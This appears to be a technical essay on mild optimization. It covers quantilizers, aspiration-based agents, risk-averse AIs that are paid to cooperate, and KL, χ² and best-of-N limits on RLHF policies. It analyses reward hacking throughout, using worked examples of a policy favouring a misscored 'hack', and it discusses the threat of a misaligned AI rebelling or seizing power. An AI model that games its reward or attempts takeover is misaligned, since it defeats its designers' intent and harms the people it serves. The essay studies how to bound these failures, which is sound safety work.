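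One reader replied to Gillen that almost any way of restraining an optimizer, including a KL penalty, is the best response to some worst-case problem. Optimality in this sense therefore does little to recommend a method unless the worst case resembles the one designers face. Gillen agreed, but argued that the worst case for which quantilizers are optimal is the right one, and that designers can measure its limit rather than guess it. Another reader expected developers to be tempted to optimize a little harder each time, since each step adds little harm until they have gone too far. A q set by a test is probably easier to defend than one chosen by hand, though the temptation remains. Gillen also conceded that a quantilizer might build a maximizer, and suggested penalizing policies that gain much more power than expected.

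### Cutting off the very top

Under some assumptions, Gillen's best policy differs slightly from a quantilizer because it excludes the highest-ranked policies when their value estimates are too noisy. The standard guarantee gives no reason to exclude them, because it assumes no knowledge of where the hidden cost lies.

In the factory example, suppose the owners make such a cut by discarding the top 0.1% of the reference, which is exactly the plan to disconnect the safety systems. They then sample from the next ten percentage points.

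| q = 0.1 | Proxy reward | Hidden cost | Guaranteed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top included | 38.7 | 6.95 | 28.2 |
| Top 0.1% removed | 38.0 | 2.0 | 27.5 |

The cut lowers the guaranteed score by only 0.7 and removes most of the actual harm. A thin cut therefore gives useful protection for a small loss in score when the proxy's worst errors are likely to be among the most extreme scores. It would help little if harmful plans made up the top 2% of the ranking instead of the top 0.1%.

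Designers who knew enough wouldn't need randomness either. If the proxy equals the true reward plus noise, and they know both distributions, they can calculate the best percentile and always take the action at that percentile. But small mistakes about the distributions, particularly the true reward's, can change the calculated percentile a lot.

### Aiming for a range

Jobst Heitzig's project SatisfIA drops both the reference and the idea that a higher score is better. Its agents try to keep measured quantities within acceptable ranges, called aspirations. *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* (2024) argues that it may be impossible to write an objective that is safe to maximize, so researchers should work on designs that don't maximize one.

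*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) gives an algorithm for meeting a target on average instead of maximizing. Suppose an agent should make 10 paperclips on average. It first picks a candidate action on any grounds it likes, such as few side effects. If the expected total after that action can be anything from 12 to 20, the action overshoots, so the agent finds a counteracting action, say one with a range of 4 to 8. It takes each action with probability one half, aiming for 12 after the candidate and 8 after the counteracting action, which averages to 10. After seeing what happens, it repeats the procedure with its new target.

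Dima and colleagues prove that the expected total will fall in the target range if some policy can achieve this. The proof assumes a correct model of an environment with finitely many states, none of which the agent can revisit. *Aspiration-based Q-learning* (2023) was an earlier attempt to have agents learn such behaviour by trial and error. Its results were promising when the agent only had to choose repeatedly among a few options, but fell short in more complex settings.

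An upper limit on the target helps with Armstrong's problem. A maximizer that was certain to produce a million paperclips would satisfy a threshold of 9, but not a target of 10. But the guarantee covers only the average, so a one in 100,000 chance of a million paperclips, and otherwise none, would also meet the target of 10. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that keep the variance low, but the basic guarantee doesn't require this preference. The project also leaves aside, for now, the possibility that an agent causes other agents to maximize.

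This approach replaces the reference with the target range and safety criteria for choosing among the actions that meet it. One criterion steers the agent away from states where it could make the future very unpredictable. An optional criterion reintroduces a reference by favoring a low KL divergence from a default policy, which might come from watching people.

The design lacks the quantilizer's protection against harms that nobody thought to list. An aspiration-based agent may often do things that people never do, as long as those actions keep the measured quantities in range and pass the safety criteria. But it gives designers direct control over the harms they can name. They can require the probability of a fire to be below one in 1,000 and the probability of success to be above 95%, and the algorithm will meet both limits if its model is right and some policy can meet them together.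 A quantilizer can't guarantee this, because its limit on fires depends on how often the reference causes them.

### Diminishing returns

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes to leave the optimizer in place and change what it wants. The AI would value extra resources less and less as it gained more of them. The recommended utility function is

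u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how quickly the returns diminish. The paper's main example uses α = 0.01. The utility can never exceed 1, so control of the universe is worth little more to this AI than a few hundred dollars.

People could then pay a misaligned AI to cooperate. Suppose it has a 50% chance of winning if it rebels and gets nothing if it fails. If it cooperates, it believes there is a 51% chance that people will pay what they promised. A risk-neutral AI would want about the whole universe in return, but this one would accept about $394. In general, if the AI starts with nothing, the payment x has to exceed

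x = −(1/α) ln(1 − p/r),

where p is the probability that rebellion succeeds and r is the probability of payment. At p = 0.90 and r = 0.91, it is still only about $451. But if p is at least as large as r, no payment is enough. The design therefore offers no protection against an AI that is nearly certain it would win, as Forethought acknowledges.

The shape of the utility function and the offer of payment take the place of the reference. The designers don't need a safe distribution to sample from, and the protection can survive even if the AI's final goals are wrong. But nothing limits how far the AI's actions may depart from human behaviour. A risk-averse AI also cooperates only while it thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion, whereas a quantilizer's bound doesn't depend on what the quantilizer believes about its chances. In a reply to a reader of Forethought's newsletter,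 one of the writers says that quantilizers are similar in spirit, but that how to train one is an open problem.

A risk-averse AI isn't a mild optimizer, either. Once it is rich, additional resources are worth almost nothing to it, so it loses very little by using them to become a tiny bit more certain that it has finished its task. The pink car example illustrates this, contrary to a newsletter reader's suggestion that diminishing returns would stop an AI from using up the world's resources for that purpose. A risk-averse AI's utility also has no lower limit, which gives severe losses enormous weight. Forethought warns that a risk-averse AI that cared only about human welfare might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a small risk of something worse, and advises against combining this kind of risk aversion with such a goal.

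Some critics would prefer AIs that take more risks. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that a takeover attempt that would probably fail would give people clearer evidence of misalignment than a deal. A reply in the LessWrong discussion of the paper is that people could buy more valuable things from risk-averse AIs without risking a successful takeover.

Recent models are mostly moving towards risk neutrality. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, gave models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a smaller certain amount. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at about 7.6 tokens, while GPT-5.6 valued it at about 9.5, which counts as risk-neutral on their scale. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, so the trend isn't inevitable. Results from these small, even-odds gambles may not predict what a model would do with a real chance to seize power.

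Training can make models more risk-averse, though unevenly. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four models to behave like it. On the main tests, two Gemma models became almost as risk-averse as they were when prompted with the description, while two Qwen models improved much less. All four also came to favour immediate rewards more, which the researchers hadn't intended.

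In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on low-stakes choices and found that the caution they learned sometimes carries over to enormous sums, but not consistently enough for a reliable failsafe. At astronomical stakes, even their best models chose the risky option, labelled "Rebel", about a third of the time.

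## What does a KL penalty do to a language model?

Satisficers, aspiration-based agents and risk-averse AIs don't use a reference distribution, but developers of language models usually penalize KL divergence from the original model, which serves as the reference.

### Where the method came from

The KL penalty comes from KL-control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximizes reward while staying close to a default policy. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) applied it to a neural network that composed melodies. The network had learned to predict the next note from existing tunes, but its own tunes lacked structure. The researchers rewarded it for obeying rules of music theory and penalized it for departing from a frozen copy of the original network, because they didn't fully trust either the rules or the data. Listeners found the resulting melodies more pleasing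 than the original network's.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) replaced the hand-written rules with human judgments. Labelers picked the best of four texts, a reward model learned to predict their picks, and the researchers fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 to raise the predicted score. They added a KL penalty to keep the outputs varied and to keep the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. In some tasks the labelers judged only style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic. This method became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

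### The objective and its solution

An action a is now a complete response to a prompt, Q is the original model and u(a) is the proxy reward. Training looks for the policy P that maximizes

Σ P(a) u(a) − β KL(P‖Q).

The number β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence. In practice, the training program samples a response a and subtracts β ln(P(a)/Q(a)) from its reward, where P is the model being trained and Q is the reference. A response that is ten times more likely under P than under Q loses about 2.3β.

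The best policy is

P\*(a) = Q(a) exp(u(a)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ Q(a) exp(u(a)/β).

Each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check that nothing does better, one can rewrite the objective as

β ln Z − β KL(P‖P\*).

The first term doesn't depend on P, and the second is at its highest, zero, only when P equals P\*.

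The penalty combines β ln Q(a), the bonus for likely actions that failed to bound a quantilizer's rival, with β times the entropy of P, which measures how widely the policy spreads its choices. With the bonus alone, the best policy always gives the same response. The entropy term keeps the policy random and removes the problem with near-duplicates. If each response splits into a million equally likely versions, the best policy still multiplies each version's reference probability by the same factor as the original response's.

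Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: an ordinary answer with a reward of 0, a good answer with a reward of 1, and a hack, which the reward model wrongly scores at 10.

| Policy | Ordinary | Good | Hack | KL from reference (nats) | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 90% | 9.99% | 0.01% | 0 | 0.10 |
| β = 5 | 88.0% | 11.9% | 0.07% | 0.003 | 0.13 |
| β = 2 | 83.4% | 15.3% | 1.4% | 0.07 | 0.29 |
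| β = 1 | 26.7% | 8.0% | 65.3% | 5.4 | 6.6 |

At β = 2, the policy is only 0.07 nats from the reference, yet the hack is about 137 times as common as under the reference. Halving β raises the hack's probability from 1.4% to 65% and makes the good answer rarer than it was before training. A developer who watched only the average proxy reward would see a large improvement.

If the rewards have a known range, a fixed β does give a ratio bound. No response can become more than

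exp((highest reward − lowest reward)/β)

times likelier than under the reference, because Z is never smaller than exp(lowest reward/β). As with a quantilizer, the expected hidden cost is then at most that many times the reference's. But the exponential makes the bound weak very quickly. In the example it is 7.4 at β = 5, 148 at β = 2 and about 22,000 at β = 1. Most reward models also have no built-in upper limit on their scores. If the hack scored 50 instead of 10, the best policy at β = 5 would choose it about 68% of the time.

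Developers sometimes choose much smaller values of β than these. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their rewards to have a standard deviation of 1 under the reference, then used β = 0.1 for summarizing news articles and 0.03 for summarizing Reddit posts. At β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the odds of a response by about 22,000 for each standard deviation of extra reward. Real training doesn't necessarily get that far. When the researchers compared a small model with the theoretical optimum, they found a large gap, most of which closed with longer training. Some of the restraint seen in practice therefore probably comes from stopping training early, and it may not hold in systems that optimize better.

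### The reference as a prior

Bayesian inference multiplies a prior distribution by the likelihood of the evidence to get a posterior distribution. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that P\* has this form, with the reference as the prior and exp(u(a)/β) acting as the likelihood.

If the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive and β = 1, the best policy is exactly the reference distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. A text with a 50% chance of being offensive is then half as likely as a certainly inoffensive text that had the same probability under the reference.

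In the three-response example, the prior odds of the hack against the ordinary answer are 1 to 9,000. At β = 1, the hack's 10 extra units of reward count as evidence that multiplies those odds by about 22,000, so the posterior odds are about 2.4 to 1 in its favour. Choosing β therefore means deciding how much weight a high score should have relative to the reference, and a given score has the same weight whether the reward model is flawed or perfect.

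The Bayesian reading also distinguishes two ways training can fail. The target P\* may be wrong, or the trained model may approximate it poorly. The 65% rate of hacking at β = 1 comes from a wrong target, so more thorough training would only bring the model closer to that target.

Korbak and colleagues give another reason for the penalty, which applies even when the reward is perfect. Without it, the best policy gives only the top-scoring response, so the model always writes the same text and is of little use. They argue that the success of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is better explained by matching a target distribution than by maximizing reward. Their evidence is that maximizing reward alone makes models repetitive, while some methods that match a target without reinforcement learning work well.

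They concede that their view offers little help in choosing β. It also doesn't explain why average reward in experiments tends to grow with the square root of the KL divergence. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, later proved an upper limit of that form for rewards whose extreme values are rare enough under the reference.

### How much rare harm a KL limit allows

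Cohen and colleagues value KL divergence because any finite limit on it rules out anything the reference never does. But a language model normally gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so this protection rarely applies to language models.

For outcomes that are merely rare, it helps to sort all responses into harmful and harmless ones. Let ε be the probability of harm under the reference and p the probability under the policy. Grouping outcomes together can't increase the KL divergence, so

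KL(P‖Q) ≥ p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)).

*Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2026) gives this inequality for any event. The two sides are equal for a policy that scales up all harmful responses by one factor and scales down all harmless ones by another. Solving for p therefore gives the exact worst case under a KL budget:

| KL budget (nats) | Worst case if the reference does harm once in 10,000 | Worst case if the reference does harm once in a million |
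|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 15.5% | 9.5% |
| 9.21 | 100% | 71% |

Making the harm 100 times rarer under the reference only about halves the worst case at 0.1 nats. Under a ratio bound, it would reduce the worst case by a factor of 100. A simpler but looser form of the inequality makes the reason easier to see:

p ≤ (KL(P‖Q) + ln 2) / ln(1/ε).

The limit that a KL budget places on harm depends on the reference's probability of harm only through its logarithm, which changes slowly. Making the reference less likely to cause harm therefore improves safety under the budget much less than one might expect.

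A harm that has probability ε under the reference model can become certain only if the KL divergence from that model is at least ln(1/ε) nats. *Upper tails for arithmetic progressions revisited* (2024), a mathematics paper, states this rule for events in general. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a divergence of 6 nats in one task and 10 in another. With a limit of 6 nats, the probability of a one in 10,000 harm can rise to about 72%, and with a limit of 10, any harm likelier than one in 22,000 can become certain.

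These are worst cases, and a policy reaches them only if the proxy reward favours the harm. But a hack that earns a high proxy reward can bring the policy close to them. In the example at β = 2, the policy's actual divergence is 0.068 nats. The worst case at that divergence is 1.7%, and the hack reaches 1.4%.

The formula applies equally to rare successes. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses it to measure how far a model has to move from its reference to solve mathematics problems it seldom gets right. Raising the rate of correct solutions from one in 10,000 to one in two takes at least 3.9 nats. That is also enough to raise an equally rare harm to one in two, so a KL budget small enough to prevent that increase in harm would also prevent the increase in correct solutions.

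### A price or a cap

A KL penalty subtracts β times the divergence from the reward, so the optimizer moves the model further from the reference only when the added reward outweighs the added penalty. The alternative is to cap the divergence directly. Mroueh compares the two methods and notes that their solutions have the same form. Under a cap, β becomes whatever value makes the divergence equal to the cap, so each cap corresponds to some penalty.

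A fixed KL penalty and a fixed KL budget behave differently when the optimizer finds a reward that nobody expected. With β fixed at 5, raising the score of a reward hack from 10 to 50 increased its probability from 0.07% to 68%. A budget of 0.1 nats would have kept that probability at or below 2.3%, however high the score. Cohen and colleagues ran into this problem with their fixed penalty, so they replaced it with a policy network that can't exceed a given budget. They raised the budget gradually during training to 10 or 20 nats per episode.

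A budget doesn't penalize divergence below its cap, so the optimizer will diverge up to the cap for even a tiny gain in reward. The cap may also apply only on average. Mroueh's version averages over prompts, so a budget of 0.1 nats would allow a divergence of 10 nats on one prompt in 100 and none on the rest. The two-outcome formula would still hold for the overall rate of harm, but on those few prompts a rare harm could become certain.

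Ziegler and colleagues found that training runs with the same β could end up at quite different distances from the reference, depending on random details of the run. In some experiments, they therefore set a target divergence and had the program adjust β during training, raising it by up to 2% per step when the divergence was above the target and lowering it when the divergence was below. This makes runs easier to compare, but it doesn't guarantee that they reach the target.

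### Best-of-N

Best-of-N leaves the model unchanged. It draws N responses from the reference and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, prove that its KL divergence from the reference is at most

ln N − (N − 1)/N,

which is 1.4 nats for N = 10 and 3.6 nats for N = 100. Earlier papers had treated this formula as the exact value. It can be far too high if the reference often repeats itself. With two equally likely responses, for example, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, however large N is. The formula is nearly exact when the N draws are unlikely to include any duplicates.

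A simpler argument gives a much stronger limit on rare harms. Best-of-N can return a response only if it appears among the N draws, and the chance of that is at most N times its reference probability. So

P(a) ≤ N Q(a),

which is the guarantee of a quantilizer with q = 1/N. If the reference does harm once in 10,000 responses, best-of-10 does so at most once in 1,000. Someone who knew only that the policy was within 1.4 nats of the reference would have to allow for harm about 21% of the time.

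*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives the exact factor for a response as N F^(N−1), where F is the fraction of the reference's responses whose reward is no higher than that response's, provided that ties are negligible. With N = 10, the very best responses become almost ten times likelier, and the median response becomes about 50 times rarer. A quantilizer would give the lower-ranked responses zero probability.

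The three methods give very different results in the example with one hack. The table uses β = 1.34 because that value puts the KL-penalized policy about as far from the reference as best-of-10.

| Policy | Good answer | Hack | KL from reference (nats) | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 1.34 | 16.4% | 13.6% | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Best-of-10 | 65.0% | 0.1% | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 2.3 | 1.0 |

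At the same KL divergence, the penalized policy hacks more than 100 times as often as best-of-10. It also gets the highest proxy reward, because its formula maximizes proxy reward for a given divergence. The quantilizer has the largest KL divergence from the reference, but it hacks no more often than best-of-10 and nearly always gives the good answer.

Best-of-N does well here because it uses only the ranking of the responses, so it doesn't matter whether the hack scores 10 or 10 million. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) shows that best-of-N also solves a KL-penalized problem, with β = 1/(N − 1) and a different reward, which is essentially the logarithm of a response's percentile under the reference. This reward can be extremely low for a very bad response, but it has an upper limit, so a hack can't earn an extremely high score. Sessa and colleagues suspect that this makes it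 more robust to reward hacking.

Other theorems suggest that the choice between the two methods hardly matters, but they leave open whether this holds for rare hacks. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that best-of-N approaches the KL-limited optimum in a simplified model of long outputs. The proof covers typical outputs, and the paper only conjectures a similar result for atypical ones, which would include rare hacks. Mroueh bounds the gap for finite N, but the bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, so it is almost uninformative for a reward as extreme as the hack's.

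Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that with an imperfect reward model, the quality of best-of-N's responses can fall once N passes a certain point. Increasing N also brings diminishing gains. Beirami and colleagues show that best-of-N's response beats a fresh one from the reference, as judged by the proxy, at most N/(N + 1) of the time. Going from N = 10 to N = 100 raises this ceiling from 91% to 99% but makes the limit on harm ten times weaker.

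The main practical drawback of best-of-N is that every answer takes N samples. Sessa and colleagues avoid this by training a model to imitate best-of-N with a single sample. Their model only approximates the best-of-N distribution, so the ratio bound no longer holds automatically. In the version they recommend, the reference also changes. The model learns to imitate best-of-2 from a recent copy of itself, then replaces that copy and repeats. Best-of-2 applied to best-of-2 is best-of-4, so even if the model imitated best-of-2 exactly in every round, ten rounds could make a rare harm up to 1,024 times as common as under the original reference.

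## Which measures of distance limit rare harms?

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes each action in its shortlist 100 times as likely as the reference does. Its distance from the reference can be measured as a maximum probability ratio of 100, a χ² divergence of 99, a KL divergence of 4.6 nats, or a total variation distance of 0.99. Suppose designers limit another optimizer to one of these distances and know nothing else about it. If the reference does harm in 1 of every 10,000 decisions, the worst policy within the ratio limit does harm in 1% of decisions. The worst policy does harm in 10% of decisions under the χ² limit, 57% under the KL limit, and 99% under the total variation limit.

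All four distances follow from the ratio, which is 100 for every action the quantilizer takes. The χ² divergence is the average ratio minus one, or 99. The KL divergence is the average log ratio, or ln 100 ≈ 4.6. The total variation is 0.99 because the quantilizer never takes the actions that make up 99% of the reference's probability.

For the worst cases, sort all actions into harmful and harmless. Let ε be the probability of harm under the reference and p the probability under the policy. Grouping actions can't increase any of the four distances, so each limit restricts p:

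- Ratio: p ≤ 100ε = 1%.
- χ²: (p − ε)²/(ε(1 − ε)) ≤ 99, so p ≤ ε + √(99ε(1 − ε)) ≈ 10%.
- KL: the two-outcome formula for KL budgets, solved for p at 4.6 nats, gives 57%.
- Total variation: p − ε ≤ 0.99, so p can reach 99%.

A policy can reach each of these figures by multiplying the probabilities of all harmful actions by one factor and reducing those of all harmless actions by another. The measures differ even more in how much a safer reference helps.

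| Limit | Worst case if the reference does harm once in 10,000 | Worst case if it does harm once in a million | How rare harm must be under the reference to keep the worst case at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of 100 | 1% | 0.01% | 1 in 100,000 |
| χ² of 99 | 10% | 1% | about 1 in 100 million |
| KL of 4.6 nats | 57% | 38% | about 1 in 10²⁰⁰³ |
| Total variation of 0.99 | 99% | 99% | impossible |

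If the reference becomes 100 times safer, the worst case falls by a factor of 100 under the ratio limit and a factor of 10 under χ². Under KL it falls by about a third, and under total variation it hardly changes.

Designers could guarantee that a one-in-10,000 harm stays at or below 1% by limiting χ² to 0.98, KL to 0.036 nats or total variation to 0.0099. But these tighter limits leave little room for selection. A quantilizer would have to choose from at least the top 51% to satisfy the χ² limit, the top 96% for KL and the top 99% for total variation. With a ratio limit, it could give the same guarantee while choosing from the top 1%.

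A ratio limit of R also implies that χ² is at most R − 1, KL is at most ln R and total variation is at most 1 − 1/R. None of these three limits implies a ratio limit.

### Total variation helps the highest-scoring actions

Total variation is worse than the table suggests, because optimization favors using the permitted deviation in the most dangerous way. Cohen and colleagues prove that when a policy maximizes the proxy reward within a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely than under the reference are those with the highest achievable proxy reward. This holds even if the reference perfectly imitates the people the designers trust.

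Moving one percentage point of probability uses the same amount of a total variation limit wherever the probability goes. The optimizer therefore takes probability from the lowest-scoring actions and gives all of it to the highest-scoring one. In the earlier example of a language model with one hack, the policy that scores highest on the proxy within a total variation of 0.05 raises the hack from 0.01% to 5.01% of responses and cuts the ordinary answer from 90% to 85%. The good answer stays at 9.99%. Designers add a limit because they suspect the highest-scoring behaviour is bad, but under this limit the optimizer adds probability only to that behaviour.

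### Heavy-tailed errors

KL penalizes a policy more for making a rare action common, but the penalty can still be too small. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and examines whether a KL penalty limits the error. The answer depends on how often extreme errors occur under the reference distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. Financial returns are a well-known example, while the normal distribution is light-tailed.

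If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, then for any target average proxy reward and any KL budget above zero, some policy reaches the target within the budget. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average can't rise noticeably above the reference's when the KL divergence is close to zero. The average proxy reward can then grow without limit while the average true reward stays about the same, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

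A Pareto distribution makes the arithmetic easy. Suppose the error is always at least 1 and exceeds t with probability 1/t². Its average is 2. One outcome in a million exceeds 1,000, and those outcomes average 2,000. A policy that raises their total probability to 1%, and scales everything else down evenly, has a KL divergence of

0.01 ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.08 nats.

The average error rises from 2 to 0.01 × 2,000 + 0.99 × 2 ≈ 22. The policy can reach the same average with less divergence by producing more extreme outcomes. Outcomes above one million average two million, so the policy needs to produce them only once in 100,000 times, which takes a divergence of about 0.00015 nats. In general, the policy can make outcomes above t happen about 1/t of the time, and the divergence this requires shrinks towards zero as t grows.

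The same holds for a language model that writes a response token by token and receives a reward for the finished text. Computing KL between occupancy measures instead of action distributions doesn't avoid the problem.

The result is more encouraging when errors are light-tailed. If the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises the average true reward without limit.

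In catastrophic Goodhart, the policy fails to improve true reward, but it need not cause harm. The policy in the example behaves almost exactly like the reference 99% of the time, and its true reward hardly changes. But the same mathematics applies to hidden harm. If hidden harm is heavy-tailed under the reference, as the damage from disasters often is, a policy can cause enormous expected harm with almost no KL divergence by making the worst disasters slightly more likely. Optimizing the proxy favors such a policy if those disasters score well on it.

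The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under a fixed penalty, the reward and the divergence would more likely grow together, which could allow real improvement. They are more pessimistic about a KL cap, because once a policy has a very high average proxy reward from occasional hacks, it can raise that average further by making the hacks more extreme and giving up some quality in its other responses.

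A bounded reward, such as a pass-or-fail mark, cannot have heavy tails, but bounding the reward can create a new error. If designers clip a trading agent's profits and losses, all losses beyond the limit receive the same reward, so the agent no longer has a reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one.

Choosing another measure of distance doesn't fully solve the problem either. Kwa and colleagues also study an optimizer that samples from the reference and keeps only outcomes with a proxy reward above a threshold. This is a quantilizer, with q equal to the fraction of outcomes above the threshold. If the proxy's error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the highest scores come almost entirely from errors. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of the kept outcomes therefore falls back to the reference's average. The quantilizer's ratio bound still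 limits harm, but stricter selection eventually weakens the bound without bringing any benefit. If the error's tail is light enough, stricter selection keeps raising the true reward.

Assuming that error is independent of quality is a strong assumption. Suppose only mediocre responses have any error in their scores, and that error is normally distributed with a large spread. The error is light-tailed at every level of quality, yet a high threshold selects mediocre responses whose scores were inflated by error.

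In 2024, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama 7B chat model. Most of the score distributions looked approximately normal, but Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring text found sequences so improbable that producing the best one 1% of the time would have added 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02.

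These tests suggest that heavy tails weren't the main problem for reward models of that generation. But samples of this size provide little evidence about one-in-a-million outcomes, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. Other researchers had already seen true reward fall under heavy optimization of such models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those models depend on the quality of the response, so the features that produce a very high score also make the response worse.

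### What a χ² penalty changes

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio, so a policy pays only a little more when it makes an action 10,000 times likelier instead of 1,000 times. χ² averages the ratio itself. The difference shows in the best policy under each penalty. When training maximizes

Σ P(a) u(a) − β χ²(P‖Q),

the best policy is

P(a) = Q(a) [1 + (u(a) − ū)/(2β)],

where ū is the reference's average proxy reward, as long as no probability comes out negative. Each response's probability grows in a straight line with its reward. Under a KL penalty it grows exponentially.

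In the example with one hack, the probability of the good answer rises from 10% to about 15.3% under either a KL penalty with β = 2 or a χ² penalty with β = 0.85.

| Penalty | Hack, if it scores 10 | Hack, if it scores 50 |
|---|---|---|
| KL, β = 2 | 1.4% | almost 100% |
| χ², β = 0.85 | 0.07% | 0.3% |

The χ² penalty gives the same improvement with one-twentieth as much hacking, and it also limits hacking far better when the hack scores higher than expected.

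A χ² limit of D caps the rise in any quantity's average at √D times its standard deviation under the reference. This gives no finite cap if the standard deviation is infinite, as it is for the Pareto distribution with a tail of 1/t². With a tail of 1/t³, the standard deviation is about 0.87, so a χ² limit of 1 caps the rise at 0.87. A KL limit would still allow an unlimited rise, because this tail is heavy too.

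But KL is easier to estimate than χ² or the largest ratio, because developers can average log ratios over a modest number of samples. An estimate of χ² depends heavily on a few samples with huge ratios, and no finite sample can establish the largest ratio.

A developer could enforce a ratio limit on a language model by computing each response's probability under the policy and under the reference, then discarding any response whose ratio exceeds R. Discarding a fraction d of responses makes the rest more likely, so their ratios can be as high as R/(1 − d). But a policy 10 nats from its reference has an average log ratio of 10, which corresponds to a ratio of about 22,000, so a filter with R = 100 might discard nearly everything the policy writes.

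### A bound from correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues reach χ² from a different starting point. They assume that proxy and true reward have a correlation of r > 0 under the reference. Measure each policy's gain over the reference in standard deviations, again under the reference. They prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

To see why, we can subtract r times the true reward from the proxy, with both in standard units. Under the reference, the remainder is uncorrelated with the true reward and has variance 1 − r². Moving to a policy at a given χ² can raise the remainder's average by at most √((1 − r²) χ²), so any proxy gain beyond that must come from an increase in the true reward.

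Even a strong correlation between proxy and true reward justifies only gentle selection. For a single decision with normally distributed proxy scores and a correlation of r = 0.8, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 is guaranteed to gain at least 0.25 standard deviations of true reward. The guarantee peaks at about 0.30 near q = 0.3. At q = 0.1 it is slightly negative, and at q = 0.01 it allows a loss of up to 4.1 standard deviations.

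For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some policy raises both rewards, but the bound doesn't guarantee an improvement for any policy. Maximizing the bound then leads back to the reference, which is safe but gives no improvement.

The correlation is also hard to measure when harms are rare. Suppose designers check 10,000 ordinary cases, in which the true reward has a standard deviation of 1, and find r = 0.8. Suppose also that one in a million of the reference's actions lowers the true reward by one million units but gets an average score. The designers would have a 99% chance of missing this act, but it raises the standard deviation of the true reward to about 1,000 and lowers the correlation to about 0.0008. If the act scored even one standard deviation above average, the correlation would be slightly negative and the theorem wouldn't apply. Designers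 who assume a good correlation are therefore assuming that no such act exists.

### Measuring where a policy goes

The χ² divergence in this theorem compares occupancy measures, which record how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. Language-model training usually compares the policies' action distributions instead. For a chatbot that gives one response to one prompt, the two comparisons are the same.

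Distances between action distributions and distances between occupancy measures differ when actions have lasting effects. Laidlaw and colleagues use a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes in which the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that usually gives slightly less insulin than the reference stays close to it in each action, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. The occupancy measure includes glucose levels, so it reflects the change. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that no penalty from a broad class of divergences between action distributions can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

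Because nobody can calculate an occupancy measure directly in a large environment, the researchers train a second neural network, a discriminator, to classify whether a state and action came from the policy or the reference. Its output estimates the log ratio between the two occupancy measures. For χ², training then subtracts a penalty from the reward that grows exponentially with this output.

The experiments compared the penalties in traffic, glucose control, a simulated pandemic and language-model training. In the pandemic, the policy set the level of lockdown and the proxy left out political costs. For language models, a small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

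| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as on actions |
| χ² on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as on actions |
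| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested |

All the penalties prevented the collapse caused by optimizing the proxy alone. In the glucose control task, penalties on actions did not improve on the reference, while the χ² penalty on occupancy closed about 86% of the gap between the reference and training on the true reward. In the pandemic task, the χ² penalty closed only about 11% of that gap.

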